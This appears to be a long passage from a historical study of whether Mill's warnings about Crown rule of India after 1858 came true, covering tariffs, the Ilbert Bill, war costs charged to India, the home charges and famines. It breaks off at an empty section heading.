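In March 1917 Austen Chamberlain, the Secretary of State, let India raise the duty on imported cotton cloth to 7.5 per cent to help pay for its contribution to the First World War. The tax on Indian cloth stayed at 3.5 per cent, so Indian mills had real protection for the first time since 1882. Lancashire sent deputations and fought the change in the Commons, where the government won by about two to one. The war gave ministers a strong reason to refuse Lancashire, because they could hardly accept Indian money and forbid the tax that would raise it.

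A more lasting change came in 1919. The joint committee of both Houses on the Government of India Bill warned that relations with India would suffer if Indians believed London set their tariff to suit British trade. It recommended that the Secretary of State normally stay out of tariff questions when the Government of India and the Indian legislature agreed. This became known as the fiscal autonomy convention. Parliament did not write it into the Act, so it depended on ministers keeping to it.

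In March 1921 India raised the cotton duty to 11 per cent, and a Lancashire deputation asked Edwin Montagu to intervene. He replied that he could not do so after the committee's report. India suspended its tax on mill cloth in December 1925 and abolished it the following year.

The convention fell short of full self-government, because London still appointed the Government of India and the legislature needed that government's agreement. But it gave the minister a way to refuse Lancashire. Hamilton had been unable to do so in 1895 because everyone knew he had the power to help, whereas Montagu could say that the decision belonged to someone else. Mill had wanted a strong body between the minister and the people who pressed him. On the tariff, a partly elected Indian legislature served this purpose better than the Council of India had.

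### The planters and Sir Charles Wood

Mill's larger fear was that India would be run for its British residents. The first test came in lower Bengal, where British planters advanced money to peasants, who then had to grow indigo, a plant used to make blue dye, on their own land and deliver it at a low fixed price. Many peasants could never clear the debt. In 1859–60 thousands refused to sow indigo, and some attacked the planters' factories.

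In March 1860 the Government of India passed an emergency Act, in force for six months, that let magistrates imprison peasants who broke indigo contracts. The government also appointed a commission, which found that the system was unjust and that the peasants gained nothing from it. The planters wanted permanent criminal penalties, and in 1861 the Government of India brought in a bill that would have given them much of what they wanted.

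Wood, then Secretary of State, refused to let planters have peasants jailed for breaking contracts. He held that a breach was normally a matter for the civil courts, where a planter could sue for his money. Lancashire also wanted tougher contract law, because the American Civil War was cutting off its raw cotton and buyers hoped to advance money safely to Indian growers. Wood sat in Parliament for Halifax, a cotton-manufacturing borough, but he did not change his mind.

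This counts clearly against Mill's forecast. Wood, an English cabinet minister, protected Indian peasants from British settlers, and he resisted pressure from Calcutta as well as from home. Moore notes that the legislative council in Calcutta had become an embarrassing platform for the grievances and prejudices of British residents. Wood was more independent of these residents than the officials who lived among them were.

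But legislatures in India did give planters and other employers criminal penalties against hired workers. An Act that the Calcutta legislature passed in May 1859, just before Wood took office, allowed magistrates to imprison workmen who took an advance and then failed to do the work. In 1865, while Wood was still Secretary of State, the Bengal legislature gave tea planters in Assam the power to arrest labourers who ran away. His refusal of 1861 protected peasants who farmed their own land but did little for hired workers.

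### The Ilbert Bill

The settlers' most famous campaign began in February 1883. Under the existing code, Indian magistrates could try Europeans for crimes in Calcutta, Madras and Bombay, but only British judges and magistrates could try them in the countryside. By the early 1880s a few Indians in the civil service were about to become senior enough to run districts. One of them, Behari Lal Gupta, pointed out that as a magistrate in Calcutta he could try Europeans, but he would lose that power if he were promoted to a post outside the city.

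Ripon's government proposed to remove the racial restriction in a bill introduced by Courtenay Ilbert, the law member of the viceroy's council, who later wrote the digest of Indian government. The bill would have affected very few cases, but planters feared Indian magistrates in remote districts, where planters often had disputes with their labourers. Many British residents also objected to Indian judges on principle.

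London had missed a chance to warn Ripon. Maine had written a secret memorandum on the danger of such a measure, and the Council of India wanted Hartington to send it to Ripon, but he never did. Kimberley, who succeeded Hartington, told the Council's members that they should have sent a formal warning themselves.

Thousands of British residents met in protest at Calcutta Town Hall on 28 February 1883 and set up a defence association, which raised money from planters and merchants across northern India. British volunteers in the part-time militia threatened to resign. Residents stayed away from receptions held by the viceroy, Ripon, and some discussed kidnapping him and putting him on a ship to England.

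They also used the connections at home that Mill had described. The Times published hostile reports from its Calcutta correspondent and letters from Sir James Fitzjames Stephen, a former law member. Lytton and other Conservative peers attacked the bill in the Lords. But Gladstone's cabinet, including Kimberley, continued to support the bill publicly, and neither House passed a motion forcing a retreat.

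Ripon's government in India initiated the retreat, which came in two steps. In August it proposed limiting the new power to district magistrates and sessions judges, the most senior local officials, and the cabinet agreed. When Ripon returned to Calcutta in December, he found the residents as angry as before. His advisers feared riots and doubted whether British soldiers would act against British crowds. Shortly before Christmas they made a deal with the defence association.

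Under the Act of January 1884, Indians in those senior posts could try Europeans. But any European could demand a jury, at least half of it European or American, even in a magistrate's court, where juries had not been available before. Indians received no such right, so the Act added a new racial distinction, although the bill had originally been meant to remove one.

The pressure therefore worked mainly through Calcutta. Ripon gave way because he feared disorder, and Kimberley approved a bargain he had not asked for. The campaign in Britain probably still mattered, since Ripon knew he had many enemies in the Lords and some lukewarm friends in his own party. A viceroy with complete support at home might have held out longer. But the settlers did not need a cabinet minister to defeat a measure they hated. In 1849, after a similar outcry in Calcutta, the Company's government had also dropped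 bills to put Europeans under the ordinary courts.

British settlers in India were much weaker when their opponents had votes in Britain. Griffith Evans, a Calcutta barrister who had opposed the Ilbert Bill, sat in the legislature when it restored the cotton duty in December 1894. According to the Indian Legislative Council, he welcomed the duty as the late result of an "almost unanimous remonstrance" in India. The British merchants of Calcutta, the mill-owners of Bombay and educated Indians all took the same side, but Lancashire still got a matching tax on Indian goods.

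## Did Parliament stop ministers charging British wars to India?

Parliament did little to stop ministers charging British wars to India. The Act of 1858 required its consent before ministers spent Indian revenue on wars beyond India's frontiers. Ministers usually asked for it, but only after ordering the troops to go, and both Houses then agreed. The rule did make ministers defend the charge in public, and Britain paid most of the cost of some expeditions. For the war in Afghanistan, by far the most expensive, India paid more than three-quarters.

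### The rule and its gaps

In section 55 of the Act, Parliament barred ministers from spending Indian revenue on military operations "beyond the external Frontiers" of British India without the consent of both Houses, except to repel an invasion or in cases of "other sudden and urgent Necessity".

William Gladstone had wanted a stronger rule. According to Hansard, his original clause would have stopped ministers from using the troops beyond the frontier unless Parliament agreed. Lord Palmerston objected, and another member, James Wilson, suggested restricting the money instead, which would leave the Crown's power over the army intact. Gladstone resisted, and the Commons passed his version. The Lords then replaced it with a clause from Lord Derby that was close to Wilson's proposal, and the Commons accepted it.

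The final version had several gaps:

- It covered money and not troops, so a government could start a war with Indian soldiers and settle the bill later.
- It did not say that consent had to come first.
- It did not define an urgent necessity, or fix where the external frontiers lay.
- Nobody had the job of enforcing it. An auditor had to tell Parliament if he found Indian money going to other purposes, but he examined only the accounts kept in Great Britain.

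Another section required ministers to inform Parliament when they ordered hostilities to begin, but gave them at least three months to do so. *Governance of India*, a legal commentary, calls the rule on war spending "sufficiently vague" to leave officials some discretion, and finds numerous breaches of its spirit, if not its letter.

### Abyssinia and the soldiers' pay

In 1867 the emperor of Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, was holding a British envoy and other captives. Derby's government decided to send an army from Bombay, and Sir Stafford Northcote, the Secretary of State for India, organised the expedition. When he asked the Commons for consent in November, the government was already spending Indian money, as an advance to be repaid by Britain. Hansard records him admitting that, on a strict reading, this was probably "outside the letter of the law".

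Northcote argued in defence that Palmerston's government, which included Gladstone, had done the same within eighteen months of the Act. In October 1859 India began spending money on a war in China, but ministers did not ask the Commons for a grant until the following March. Britain later repaid the cost of the troops but refused a claim of £189,000 for ships, so India bore that cost without Parliament ever consenting to it.

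In April 1867 the India Office had insisted that India should pay nothing for Abyssinia, because the dispute did not concern it. By November Northcote wanted India to go on paying the troops' ordinary wages, about £300,000 out of an estimated £3.9 million. Britain would pay everything else, including the cost of replacing any troops that India turned out to need. He gave three main reasons:

1. India would have paid these soldiers anyway, and should not "make money" by hiring them out.
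2. India sent many envoys to distant courts, so it had an interest in showing that Britain would rescue them.
3. India no longer kept a navy, and the British navy now policed its seas without charge.

His predecessor, Lord Cranborne, opposed him. The Indian National Congress's *Financial Obligations between Great Britain and India* (1931) quotes Cranborne as saying that he did not like to see India treated as "an English Barrack in the Oriental Seas". He thought that only the need to pay for troops could restrain a government tempted to go to war. The Congress collected such remarks to support a claim against Britain, but most of the people it quoted were British ministers and officials with no reason to help it.

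Cranborne had the better argument. India lost nothing by lending the soldiers only if it did not need them, and in that case its taxpayers were paying for too large an army. Britain also did not apply Northcote's principle when it sent its own soldiers to India. As the India Office complained to the War Office in 1872, India paid the full wages of British reinforcements from the day they left Britain.

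The Commons agreed to Northcote's proposal and, according to a press report in Papers Past, added a penny to the income tax to pay for the expedition. The estimate proved far too low. Britain provided £5 million over two years under the *Appropriation Act 1868*, but the final cost was nearly £9 million.

### The wars and who paid for them

The table gives the main cases. Its account of India's share of the costs comes largely from evidence that the Congress collected. Both Houses consented to every charge except the one for Perak, a Malay state, which ministers never put to them.

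| Operation | Total cost | India's share | When ministers asked Parliament | Objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abyssinia, 1867–68 | Nearly £9m | About £600,000 | After spending had begun, before most troops sailed | The India Office at first said India should pay nothing |
| Perak, 1875 | India's ordinary charges plus Britain's extra costs | £41,000 | Never | The viceroy, Lord Northbrook, protested |
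| Afghanistan, 1878–80 | Over £22m | Over £17m | Nearly four weeks after the invasion | The Council of India opposed the policy; the viceroy, Lord Lytton, supported it |
| Egypt, 1882 | £1.7m for the Indian force | £1.2m | After ordering the troops to go | A senior military official later said India should have paid nothing |
| Sudan, 1885 and 1896 | India's ordinary charges plus Britain's extra costs | About £200,000, on the Congress's figures | After ordering the troops to go | The Government of India protested in 1896 |

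The wording of the resolutions shows that Parliament had little say over the decision to fight, since it was deciding who should pay for an expedition the government had already ordered. The Abyssinian resolution, as given in Hansard, opens with the words "Her Majesty having directed a Military Expedition". Ministers used almost the same words for Afghanistan in 1878 and for the First World War in 1914.

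The Perak expedition involved the smallest sum and the clearest breach of the law. Northbrook told a royal commission in 1897 that his government's protest had gone unanswered, that ministers had never sought Parliament's consent, and that "the law was broken". Britain had still not repaid the money.

In 1896 the British government sent Indian troops to garrison Suakin, a port on the Red Sea, so that Egyptian soldiers could advance up the Nile. The Government of India could see no Indian interest in this, "however remote". It also objected that Britain charged India in full for British troops but would not pay the wages of Indian ones. India still had to pay, although its government warned that such charges exposed it to attacks "to which there is no adequate answer".

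### Afghanistan

The Act's other safeguard was the Council of India's vote on spending. In early December 1878, when the army was already in Afghanistan, Henry Fawcett asked whether the Council had approved the cost. Edward Stanhope, the under-secretary, replied that its consent "has not been necessary in any case that has hitherto occurred" (Hansard, *Afghanistan*). Fawcett had raised the same question in May, when the government moved Indian troops to Malta during a crisis with Russia. So neither of the Act's protections for Indian revenue had operated before spending on the Afghan war began.

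Stanhope asked the Commons for its consent on 16 December. Fawcett proposed an amendment stating that it would be unjust to charge India with the war's "extraordinary expenses", as recorded in Hansard's *Adjourned Debate Resumed*. Under his plan India would still have paid the soldiers' ordinary wages, as it had for Abyssinia. The House rejected the amendment. According to Hansard, one critic called the government's resolution "an absolute and unlimited Vote of Credit on the Indian Exchequer" because it set no limit of time or amount.

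His worry was justified. The fighting resumed in September 1879, and Hansard records that by February 1880 ministers had still not promised that Britain would share the new costs. Indians had no government of their own that could refuse to pay. Fawcett then pointed out that ministers had officially described the war as serving both countries. The Congress also quotes his comparison with southern Africa, where he expected British taxpayers to pay about £5 million for a war on behalf of a self-governing colony.

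Gladstone, then in opposition, agreed that Britain should pay a "solid and substantial sum". After he won the election in spring 1880, his government contributed £5 million, less than a quarter of the cost. The payment followed from the change of government, so British voters did more for India's taxpayers in 1880 than Parliament's right of consent had done in 1878. But Gladstone's government also charged India £1.2 million for Egypt in 1882. Northbrook, who had been in that cabinet, later thought Britain should have paid half of the £1.7 million total, rather than less than a third.

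### Where India ended

Ministers did not need Parliament's consent for a campaign if they could class it as inside India's frontier. When asked in March 1895 about several years of spending on the north-west, Sir Edward Grey said that none of the operations there had been "held to fall within the scope of Section 55", according to Hansard. The Congress estimates that expeditions in the region cost nearly £13 million between 1882 and 1891, excluding soldiers' ordinary pay.

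John Morley gave a similar answer in Hansard (1908) about an expedition against the Zakka Khel, a clan living near the Khyber Pass. He said the section did not apply because their land lay within the external frontier. The British did not administer this land as they did the Punjab, but it was on India's side of the boundary they had agreed with the Afghan ruler in 1893. Morley's reading was natural, and India had a much better reason to pay for its own border than for a garrison in the Sudan. But his reading left the government free to fight a long series of expensive campaigns without asking either House.

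### The home charges

War costs were only part of the argument over what India owed Britain. Every year the Government of India also paid the home charges, its expenses in Britain. Around 1900 these came to about £17 million. More than half was interest on debt and payments for railways, and the rest went mainly on pensions and leave pay, military costs, government stores and the India Office.

The interest was the least disputed part, because investors had lent the money and India had to repay them. Much of the money had also paid for railways that Indians used. It is much less clear that India should have owed all of the debt, because some of it arose from Britain's refusal to share the cost of suppressing the rebellion of 1857. The permanent debt, including loans raised in India, rose from £51.3 million in April 1857 to £97 million five years later. In 1872 the India Office argued that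 Britain would have paid most of the cost of a comparable emergency anywhere else in the empire.

Most of the disputed charges were for services that helped both countries, so the argument was over India's fair share. India paid to bring British troops to India and take them home, and for much of the garrison at Aden, a port on the sea route from Britain. It also helped to pay for British diplomats in Persia.

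### The Welby Commission

In May 1895 the government appointed a royal commission under Lord Welby, a former head of the Treasury, to examine Indian spending. According to the British Library's description of the commission's records, it also had to consider how Britain and India should divide the cost of "purposes in which both were interested". The commission took five years. Dadabhai Naoroji, Sir William Wedderburn and W. S. Caine, who were sympathetic to Indian complaints, signed a minority report.

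The whole commission agreed that India was paying too much for some shared services. According to Hansard's *Indian Expenditure*, it recommended that Britain contribute £50,000 a year towards the India Office, £72,000 for Aden and £5,000 for the mission in Persia. It also wanted Britain to pay half the cost of moving troops to and from India, a share the India Office put at £130,000. These sums add up to £257,000.

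The government gave India exactly that amount of relief each year from April 1901, as Hansard (1900) records, but it changed the items. The India Office's letter to the Treasury, in Qatar Digital Library's *Diplomatic and consular expenditure*, lists no grant towards the India Office and a larger contribution for Aden. The change mattered little to the Indian treasury, but an annual grant for the India Office might have given the Commons a regular chance to examine the Office's spending.

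The minority also wanted Britain to pay a lump sum for past overcharges. The Spectator (1900) thought the minority's report "may safely be disregarded" because the three men plainly wanted Indians to replace Englishmen in the civil service. That was a poor reason to dismiss a claim about money. The relief was worth about 1.5 per cent of the home charges. At that rate, Britain would have taken nearly seventy years to repay what India had spent on the Afghan war.

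### Consent from the taxpayers who gained

British taxpayers saved whatever India paid towards a war, so Parliament had to protect Indians from a charge that benefited its own voters. Fawcett and Cranborne both argued against their own taxpayers' interests, but the saving gave a majority of members little reason to refuse the charge.

Members may also have approved the charges because they feared that refusing would undermine troops already in the field. That fear cannot explain the Afghan vote, because Fawcett's amendment would have left the army where it was and made Britain pay more of the cost. Party loyalty probably mattered too, but Conservative and Liberal governments both charged wars to India.

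Unlike India, Australia and Canada had their own legislatures. A parliamentary committee asked Sir Charles Trevelyan, a former governor of Madras, about a suggestion that they would have indignantly refused to help pay for the war in Abyssinia. He replied that, as an honest man, he could see "no real difference" between their interest in the war and India's. The episode fits Mill's warning about governments that answer to people other than those they govern.

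The requirement of Parliament's consent still had some value. Ministers had to state and defend India's share of a war's cost, and in Abyssinia and the Sudan they limited that share to the troops' ordinary pay. They may have asked for less because they expected a debate, although officials had divided costs the same way before 1858.

The First World War involved far larger sums. In September 1914 an Indian member of the viceroy's legislative council proposed that India share the cost. Lord Hardinge, the viceroy, limited the offer to the troops' ordinary costs, which he put at about £1 million if the war ended by the following spring. Parliament consented in November. The Congress complains that this also made India pay for transport, but the only transport costs the resolution covered were the normal running costs of the Government of India's own ships.

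In 1917 India gave Britain £100 million, nearly twice its central government's annual prewar revenue. Officials in India and London had arranged the gift before the legislative council heard of it. In September 1918 the Government of India proposed to cover another £45 million of war costs. This time the council debated the proposal at length, and the conditions attached to it eventually reduced the sum to about £26 million. The council had an official majority and few elected members, but Indian taxpayers finally had some representation in the decision.

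## Would the Company have done better?

The Company would probably not have governed India much better than the Crown did. Most of the abuses that Mill expected from ministers had already occurred while ministers and the Company shared power, and some of what made them worse after 1858 would have affected India under either government. Mill's argument about procedure is stronger. The directors had the right to prepare the first draft of most instructions, and the Crown's system soon lost any real equivalent.

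### The same abuses before 1858

The first Afghan war, of 1838–42, was as much a British war as the second. In *The Economic History of India in the Victorian Age*, the retired civil servant and nationalist Romesh Chunder Dutt (1904) traces it to Lord Palmerston, then foreign secretary, who wanted to check Russia in the East. Lord Auckland, the governor-general, invaded Afghanistan to replace its ruler with one who would depend on Britain. In January 1842 about 4,000 soldiers and 12,000 camp followers retreated from Kabul, and nearly all died or were captured by the Afghans.

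The directors had not approved the first Afghan war. Henry St George Tucker, their chairman in 1835, had already persuaded the Board of Control that British diplomacy against Russia in Persia was a European question, though India still had to pay £12,000 a year towards it. When the war ended, the directors and shareholders pressed Britain to share the £15 million cost, but India paid all of it. In 1880 Britain contributed £5 million to the second Afghan war, so Indian taxpayers got slightly better terms under the Crown than the Company had been able to win for them.

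Party politics influenced Auckland's appointment as governor-general under the Company. In 1834 the directors chose Sir Charles Metcalfe, an experienced Indian administrator. The Liberal ministry refused him because, according to Dutt, it privately wanted a party man. The ministry then fell, and the Conservatives appointed Lord Heytesbury. In April 1835 the Liberals returned to office, cancelled his appointment before he had sailed and sent Auckland instead. In 1868 Gladstone faced almost the same situation, but he let Disraeli's choice, Lord Mayo, go to India. On this evidence, the parties behaved better after the transfer to the Crown than before it.

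British manufacturers had also done well under the Company. Dutt describes how Britain taxed Indian textiles heavily while British goods entered India at almost nominal rates. Parliament asked how India could grow cotton for British looms but did not ask how to improve Indian ones. Dutt thought India had ceased to be a great manufacturing country well before 1858. He probably overstates the effect of the duties, since machine production in Lancashire would have hurt Indian weavers even with equal tariffs. But the duties do show that the directors had not kept British commercial interests out of Indian policy.

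### What else changed

Some things that went wrong after 1858 had no close parallel under the Company, but the transfer to the Crown may not have caused them. Dodwell thought the dominant fact of the period was that steamships, railways, telegraphs and newspapers were shrinking the world. These would have changed relations between London and Calcutta even if the Company had kept control. The table lists the main changes and the forecasts that each might explain.

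| Change | Forecast it could help to explain | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| The rebellion of 1857 | Interests: its cost led India to raise the import duties that Lancashire then attacked, and it made British settlers more hostile to Indians | Why ministers gave way to Lancashire |
| The telegraph | Council: a minister and a viceroy could settle a question before any adviser saw it. Party: British voters could follow an Indian war as it happened | Sir Charles Wood's control over drafts, which he took ten years before the direct cables |
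| The Suez Canal | Interests: cheaper freight increased the trade at stake and brought more Britons to India | The older pressure for favourable tariffs |
| Wider British voting rights | Interests and party: the Reform Act of 1867 roughly doubled the electorate and enfranchised many mill workers | The partisan debate over Lord Canning in 1858 |
| Indian nationalism | Party: it put self-government on Parliament's agenda and so divided the Conservatives in the 1930s | The party conflict over Afghanistan in 1876–80 |

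The ignorance forecast needs no such explanation, because Presidents of the Board had come and gone just as quickly as the Secretaries of State.

The telegraph would have damaged the Company's system more than any of the other changes. The slow exchange of drafts between the directors and the Board suited a correspondence that took months. Once a viceroy could expect an answer within days, ministers would have wanted a faster route. They would probably have sent more business through the Secret Committee or asked Parliament to shorten the procedure.

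Timing helps somewhat to separate these causes from the transfer. Wood took control of the drafts within two years of the Act, which he could do only because it had given the drafting to his own department. The transfer therefore best explains the loss of the independent first draft. The repeal of the cotton duties came about twenty years later, after the franchise had widened, a new canal had opened and Bombay's mills had grown.

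### Dutt's half-agreement with Mill

Dutt is the most useful source supporting Mill because he had no wish to defend the Company. Nearly half a century later, he called Mill's attack on the minister's "unchecked power" unanswerable. He thought many people would by then agree that a strong and independent body "might have tempered the action of the Crown Minister" and given India a better administration.

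But Dutt added that the directors, though independent, had looked after the shareholders' interests and not those of Indians. He thought Parliament should have cured that defect in 1858, but it removed the directors' power and created no independent body to speak for Indians. He therefore thought that Mill had correctly identified the danger, but that keeping the Company would not have been an adequate remedy.

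Dutt's account of the land tax, the government's largest source of revenue, also complicates the claim that the trouble began in 1858. In northern India the Company at first demanded 83 per cent of the rental, then reduced this to 75 per cent, 66 per cent and finally, in 1855, 50 per cent. It had fixed the tax permanently in Bengal in 1793, but refused to do the same elsewhere because it wanted its revenue to grow. Under the Crown, Canning and Lawrence as viceroys, and Wood and Northcote as ministers, favoured fixing it more widely. By Dutt's own account, the early ministers had a more generous policy than the Company's directors.

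The government dropped the idea of a permanent settlement in 1883. Lord Ripon, as viceroy, proposed a compromise under which the land tax would normally rise only if prices did. He left India in December 1884, and the Secretary of State rejected the scheme the following month. A minister in London had overruled a plan that officials in India had spent years preparing, much as Mill had feared. But the Company's directors had themselves turned down a permanent settlement to protect revenue, so there is little reason to think they would have welcomed Ripon's limit on tax increases.

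B. R. Ambedkar, who later led the drafting of independent India's constitution, took a similar view in *Administration and Finance of the East India Company*, which he wrote as a student in 1915. He thought that events had borne out Mill's comparison of the first two bills of 1858, and that the Act encouraged autocracy, secrecy and irresponsibility. But he also asked whether Company and Crown had differed much in the "vital respect" of giving Indians a voice in their own government.

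Both men objected to the price of the transfer. Dutt wrote that the Crown took over the empire "without paying a shilling". Parliament made India responsible for the Company's debts, about £70 million, and for the dividend on its stock, so Indian taxpayers bought out the shareholders. They also had to meet the cost of suppressing the rebellion, which Dutt puts at over £40 million.

Lord Stanley told the Commons in February 1859 that a British guarantee of the Indian debt could cut the interest by £750,000 to £1 million a year, though he did not propose one. John Bright opposed the idea that August because he feared that officials in India would exhaust Indian revenue and then start spending British money that British voters could not control. Dutt replied that voters who shared the liability would soon have stopped neglecting India and demanded control over its spending. Dutt was probably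 right that they would have paid more attention, but they might have used their influence to cut spending that Indians needed.

### The case against the Company

Sir George Cornewall Lewis, Chancellor of the Exchequer in Palmerston's government, made the most thorough attack on the Company in the Commons on 12 February 1858. According to Hansard, he said that no civilised government had ever been "more corrupt, more perfidious, and more rapacious" than the Company between 1765 and 1784. In those years the Company ruled territory with very little supervision, and its servants plundered provinces, partly to send money home. Lewis relied largely on the findings of two parliamentary committees from the early 1780s. He dated everything good in the Company's record from 1784, when Parliament placed it under the Board of Control.

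This was a fair answer to the Company's boast about its record, but it does not refute Mill's forecasts. Lewis compared the Company alone with the Company under a minister. Mill was comparing the Company under a minister with a minister without the Company, which nobody had yet seen in India in February 1858. The improvement after 1784 is just as consistent with Mill's belief that two authorities governed better than one.

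Lewis's argument about responsibility was stronger. He complained that the President of the Board could tell Parliament that the directors had been slow or unclear, and members could not find out whom to blame. He argued that "if Parliament wishes to exact responsibility it must also concentrate power". Acton Smee Ayrton, another supporter of the bill, added that the directors gave their advice as a body, sometimes by a majority of one, so no individual had to answer for it.

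Sir George Wingate, a former revenue official, made the same complaint, but to argue that Britain should accept liability for India's debt. In a passage that Ambedkar quotes, he wrote that ministers had decided Indian policy all along and the Company was "simply a convenient screen". Mill had warned that a weak Council would screen the minister, but his opponents thought the Court of Directors had been doing so for decades.

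The dispute over who left India short of British troops in 1857 shows how hard it was to assign blame. William Vansittart, who had lived in India, told the Commons that three infantry regiments had left Bengal between 1854 and 1856, reducing the total from twenty-one to eighteen. He blamed the British government for annexing Awadh without sending men to hold it. In *The Company and the Crown* (1866), Hovell-Thurlow blamed the directors, who had to pay for British regiments stationed in India and so welcomed the saving when some left for the Crimean War. Both explanations may be true, since ministers and directors each had a reason to let the regiments go.

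The Company's critics also attacked its patronage. Ayrton said the directors had about 400 military cadetships to give away each year and treated them as private property. An officer's widow who wanted a place for her son had to go from director to director. Mill had conceded that family connections influenced appointments, but he valued the system because party politics did not. Indians could not get these posts under either principle, so the distinction mattered little to them.

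Bright's main complaint was that the Company had neglected India. In June 1858 he told the Commons that Manchester had spent more on its water supply than the Company had spent on public works in all of India between 1834 and 1848. He represented cotton interests that wanted Indian roads and irrigation for cheap raw cotton, but these works would also have benefited Indian farmers. He also distrusted the proposed replacement for the Company. He wanted to abolish the office of governor-general and divide India into several governments of equal rank, each small enough for its rulers to know.

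### The defence, and the Company that would have survived

The Company's defenders could already compare its record with the Crown's in Ceylon, a Crown colony just off the Indian coast. Sir James Elphinstone told the Commons that Ceylon's planned railway, first proposed in 1845, had only just reached the survey stage, while the Company had 400 or 500 miles of line in operation. He also complained that the colonial secretary in Ceylon was a minister's son-in-law, which is some evidence for Mill's view of the Crown's colonial offices. The difference in railways is weak evidence about the merits of the two systems, because India was much larger and its government could guarantee railway investors a return from a far bigger revenue.

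Thomas Baring, who presented the Company's petition, listed its achievements since 1853, including three universities, grants to private schools, police reform and a law allowing Hindu widows to remarry. But the universities came from an education despatch that Wood, a minister, had issued. Another speaker, in Hansard, thought the Company's supporters claimed special credit for benefits, such as order and secure property, that any strong British government would have brought. His objection applies equally to the Crown's later claims about railways and peace.

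The evidence from inquiries had a similar weakness. According to Hansard, one member complained during the debates of 1853 that all eighteen witnesses a committee had examined under one heading were connected in some way with the directors or the Board. Mill testified in the inquiries of that time, and he was as well informed as anyone. But committees that heard mainly from administrators were likely to learn more about how the system was supposed to work than about how it treated the people under it.

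The answer also depends on which Company we imagine continuing after 1858. Banglapedia's *India Act, 1858* calls it "a shadow of its former self by 1853". Its stock traded on the open market, and in Hansard's *The Government of India No 3 Bill*, Stanley says that the shareholders had no special knowledge of India and that their interest in governing it well was "indirect and remote".

Those shareholders had a guaranteed dividend, so they would have lost nothing directly if ministers had repealed the cotton duty. The Act of 1833 also allowed Parliament to buy them out from April 1874. Lord Salisbury and Lord Northbrook began quarrelling over that duty the following year. Even if the Company had survived the rebellion, ministers could have abolished it or remodelled its Court before the dispute in which India most needed an independent voice.

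Parliament had taken powers or privileges from the Company at almost every review since 1773, and it later weakened the Council of India in much the same way. It would probably have weakened a surviving Court of Directors too, though the Court's right to draft despatches might have slowed the process.

Only eight years after the transfer, Hovell-Thurlow, who had served in India under the second viceroy, Lord Elgin, thought it impossible to question "the justice and necessity of this change". But he also believed that Parliament did harm when it tried to control the details of Indian finance and administration, and he compared this with its attempt to tax the American colonies. His fear proved exaggerated, since Parliament soon showed little interest in such details.

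### Famine under both governments

Famine killed far more Indians than any of the wars charged to Indian revenue, so it is an important test of the two governments. But the death tolls are very uncertain. The first census that aimed to cover British India dates from 1871–72, and officials registered deaths badly even after that. Starving people often died of cholera or malaria, and only some estimates count these deaths. Several famines also crossed into princely states. The figures below include official and later historical estimates, which differ widely.

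| Famine | Government | Estimated deaths | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengal, 1769–70 | The Company, before the Board of Control | About 1 million to 10 million | Very little relief, and continued tax collection |
| Agra and the upper Ganges, 1837–38 | The Company under the Board | About 800,000 | Public works for those who could work, and mostly charity for the rest |
| Bihar, 1873–74 | The Crown | Very few | Large government imports of rice from Burma |
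| Southern, western and northern India, 1876–79 | The Crown | About 6 million to 10 million | Relief works on very low wages, while grain exports continued |
| Much of India, 1896–1902 | The Crown | About 6 million to 19 million | Larger relief works, under written rules |
| Bengal, 1943 | The Crown, with an elected provincial ministry | About 1.5 million to over 3 million | Late and inadequate relief |

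The worst famine under the Company came before ministers supervised the Company. Warren Hastings, the governor of Bengal, reported in 1772 that perhaps a third of the people had died, and that the Company had still collected more land revenue in 1771 than in 1768. The highest estimate of the deaths comes from his figure, which some modern historians think is far too high. But few dispute that the Company put its revenue first.

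The Crown's record is not consistently better or worse than the Company's. In 1874 Northbrook's government, with Salisbury as Secretary of State, spent more than £6 million on relief in Bihar and neighbouring districts, including the purchase of nearly half a million tons of rice. Hardly anyone starved, but critics called the spending wasteful, and their criticism influenced later relief. In 1877 Lord Lytton sent Sir Richard Temple, who had directed the Bihar relief, to Madras. Temple cut the relief wage there to about a pound of grain a day plus a small sum in cash, which was too little for many labourers to survive on.

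Salisbury was the minister in office during both famines, and the form of government barely changed between them. The viceroy and the government's willingness to spend did change, and the drought of 1876–78 covered a much larger area. It is therefore difficult to blame the deaths on the abolition of the Company. The belief that officials should leave the grain trade alone also dated from Company rule. Thomas Malthus had taught political economy for nearly thirty years at Haileybury, the Company's college for its civil servants, and most of the senior officials who failed in Orissa had joined the service under the Company.

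After 1880 a commission's findings led to the famine codes, which set out when local officials should open relief works and what they should pay. The codes improved on anything the Company had left, though they did not prevent the enormous death tolls around 1900. Population growth may have increased the danger. Dodwell estimates that the Indian population rose by about a third after the rebellion, and that farmers in Madras more than trebled the cultivated area after 1853, moving onto poorer land.

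Dutt argued that India as a whole always grew enough food, even in 1897 and 1900, but that people in the stricken districts were too poor to buy it. He cited a case from his own career, when a cyclone and storm wave destroyed crops in eastern Bengal in 1876. Peasants there paid light rents and used their savings to buy shiploads of rice, and he saw no general famine. He concluded that lower land taxes elsewhere would have made famines rarer.

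In 1902, Lord Curzon's government replied to Dutt's earlier writings by arguing that drought was the main cause of famine, and that famine had also struck lightly taxed districts. Eastern Bengal had other advantages, including rivers that could carry rice into the villages. Bengal still had its permanent settlement of the land tax in 1943, when it suffered the worst Indian famine of the twentieth century. Dutt was right that poverty turned crop failures into famines, but he relied too much on the land tax to explain the poverty.

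### What historians say about Mill

Historians have studied what Mill thought about India more than whether his forecasts came true. Moir doubts that Company and Crown rule looked very different at the time, and Moore takes a favourable view of how Wood used his authority. Both views count against Mill's forecasts.

Lynn Zastoupil, in *John Stuart Mill and India*, connects Mill's opinions with his daily work at East India House. He finds that Mill moved away from his father's contempt for Indian institutions and learned from administrators who thought British rule had to work through Indian elites and respect Indian opinion. The education draft of 1836 fits this account. The account also explains why Mill valued the Company's knowledge highly, since he associated it with these administrators rather than the officials who had provoked the rebellion.

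Jennifer Pitts is more critical in *A Turn to Empire*, arguing that Mill divided the world too crudely into civilised and backward peoples, and trusted trained administrators to rule the latter without abusing their power. He examined the motives of settlers and politicians closely, but gave much less attention to what the Company's officials stood to gain. Their salaries, pensions and promotion, like his own, depended on British control.

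Karuna Mantena's *Alibis of Empire* describes how, in the decades after the rebellion, British thinkers such as Sir Henry Maine lost confidence in reforming Indian society and began to justify British rule as a way of protecting that society from collapse. This change is another reason for caution about the comparison. Mill had defended the Company as a government that was preparing India for improvement. If officials had largely given up that aim by the 1880s, a Court of Directors filled with retired officials would probably have given it up too.

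### Power answerable to Indians

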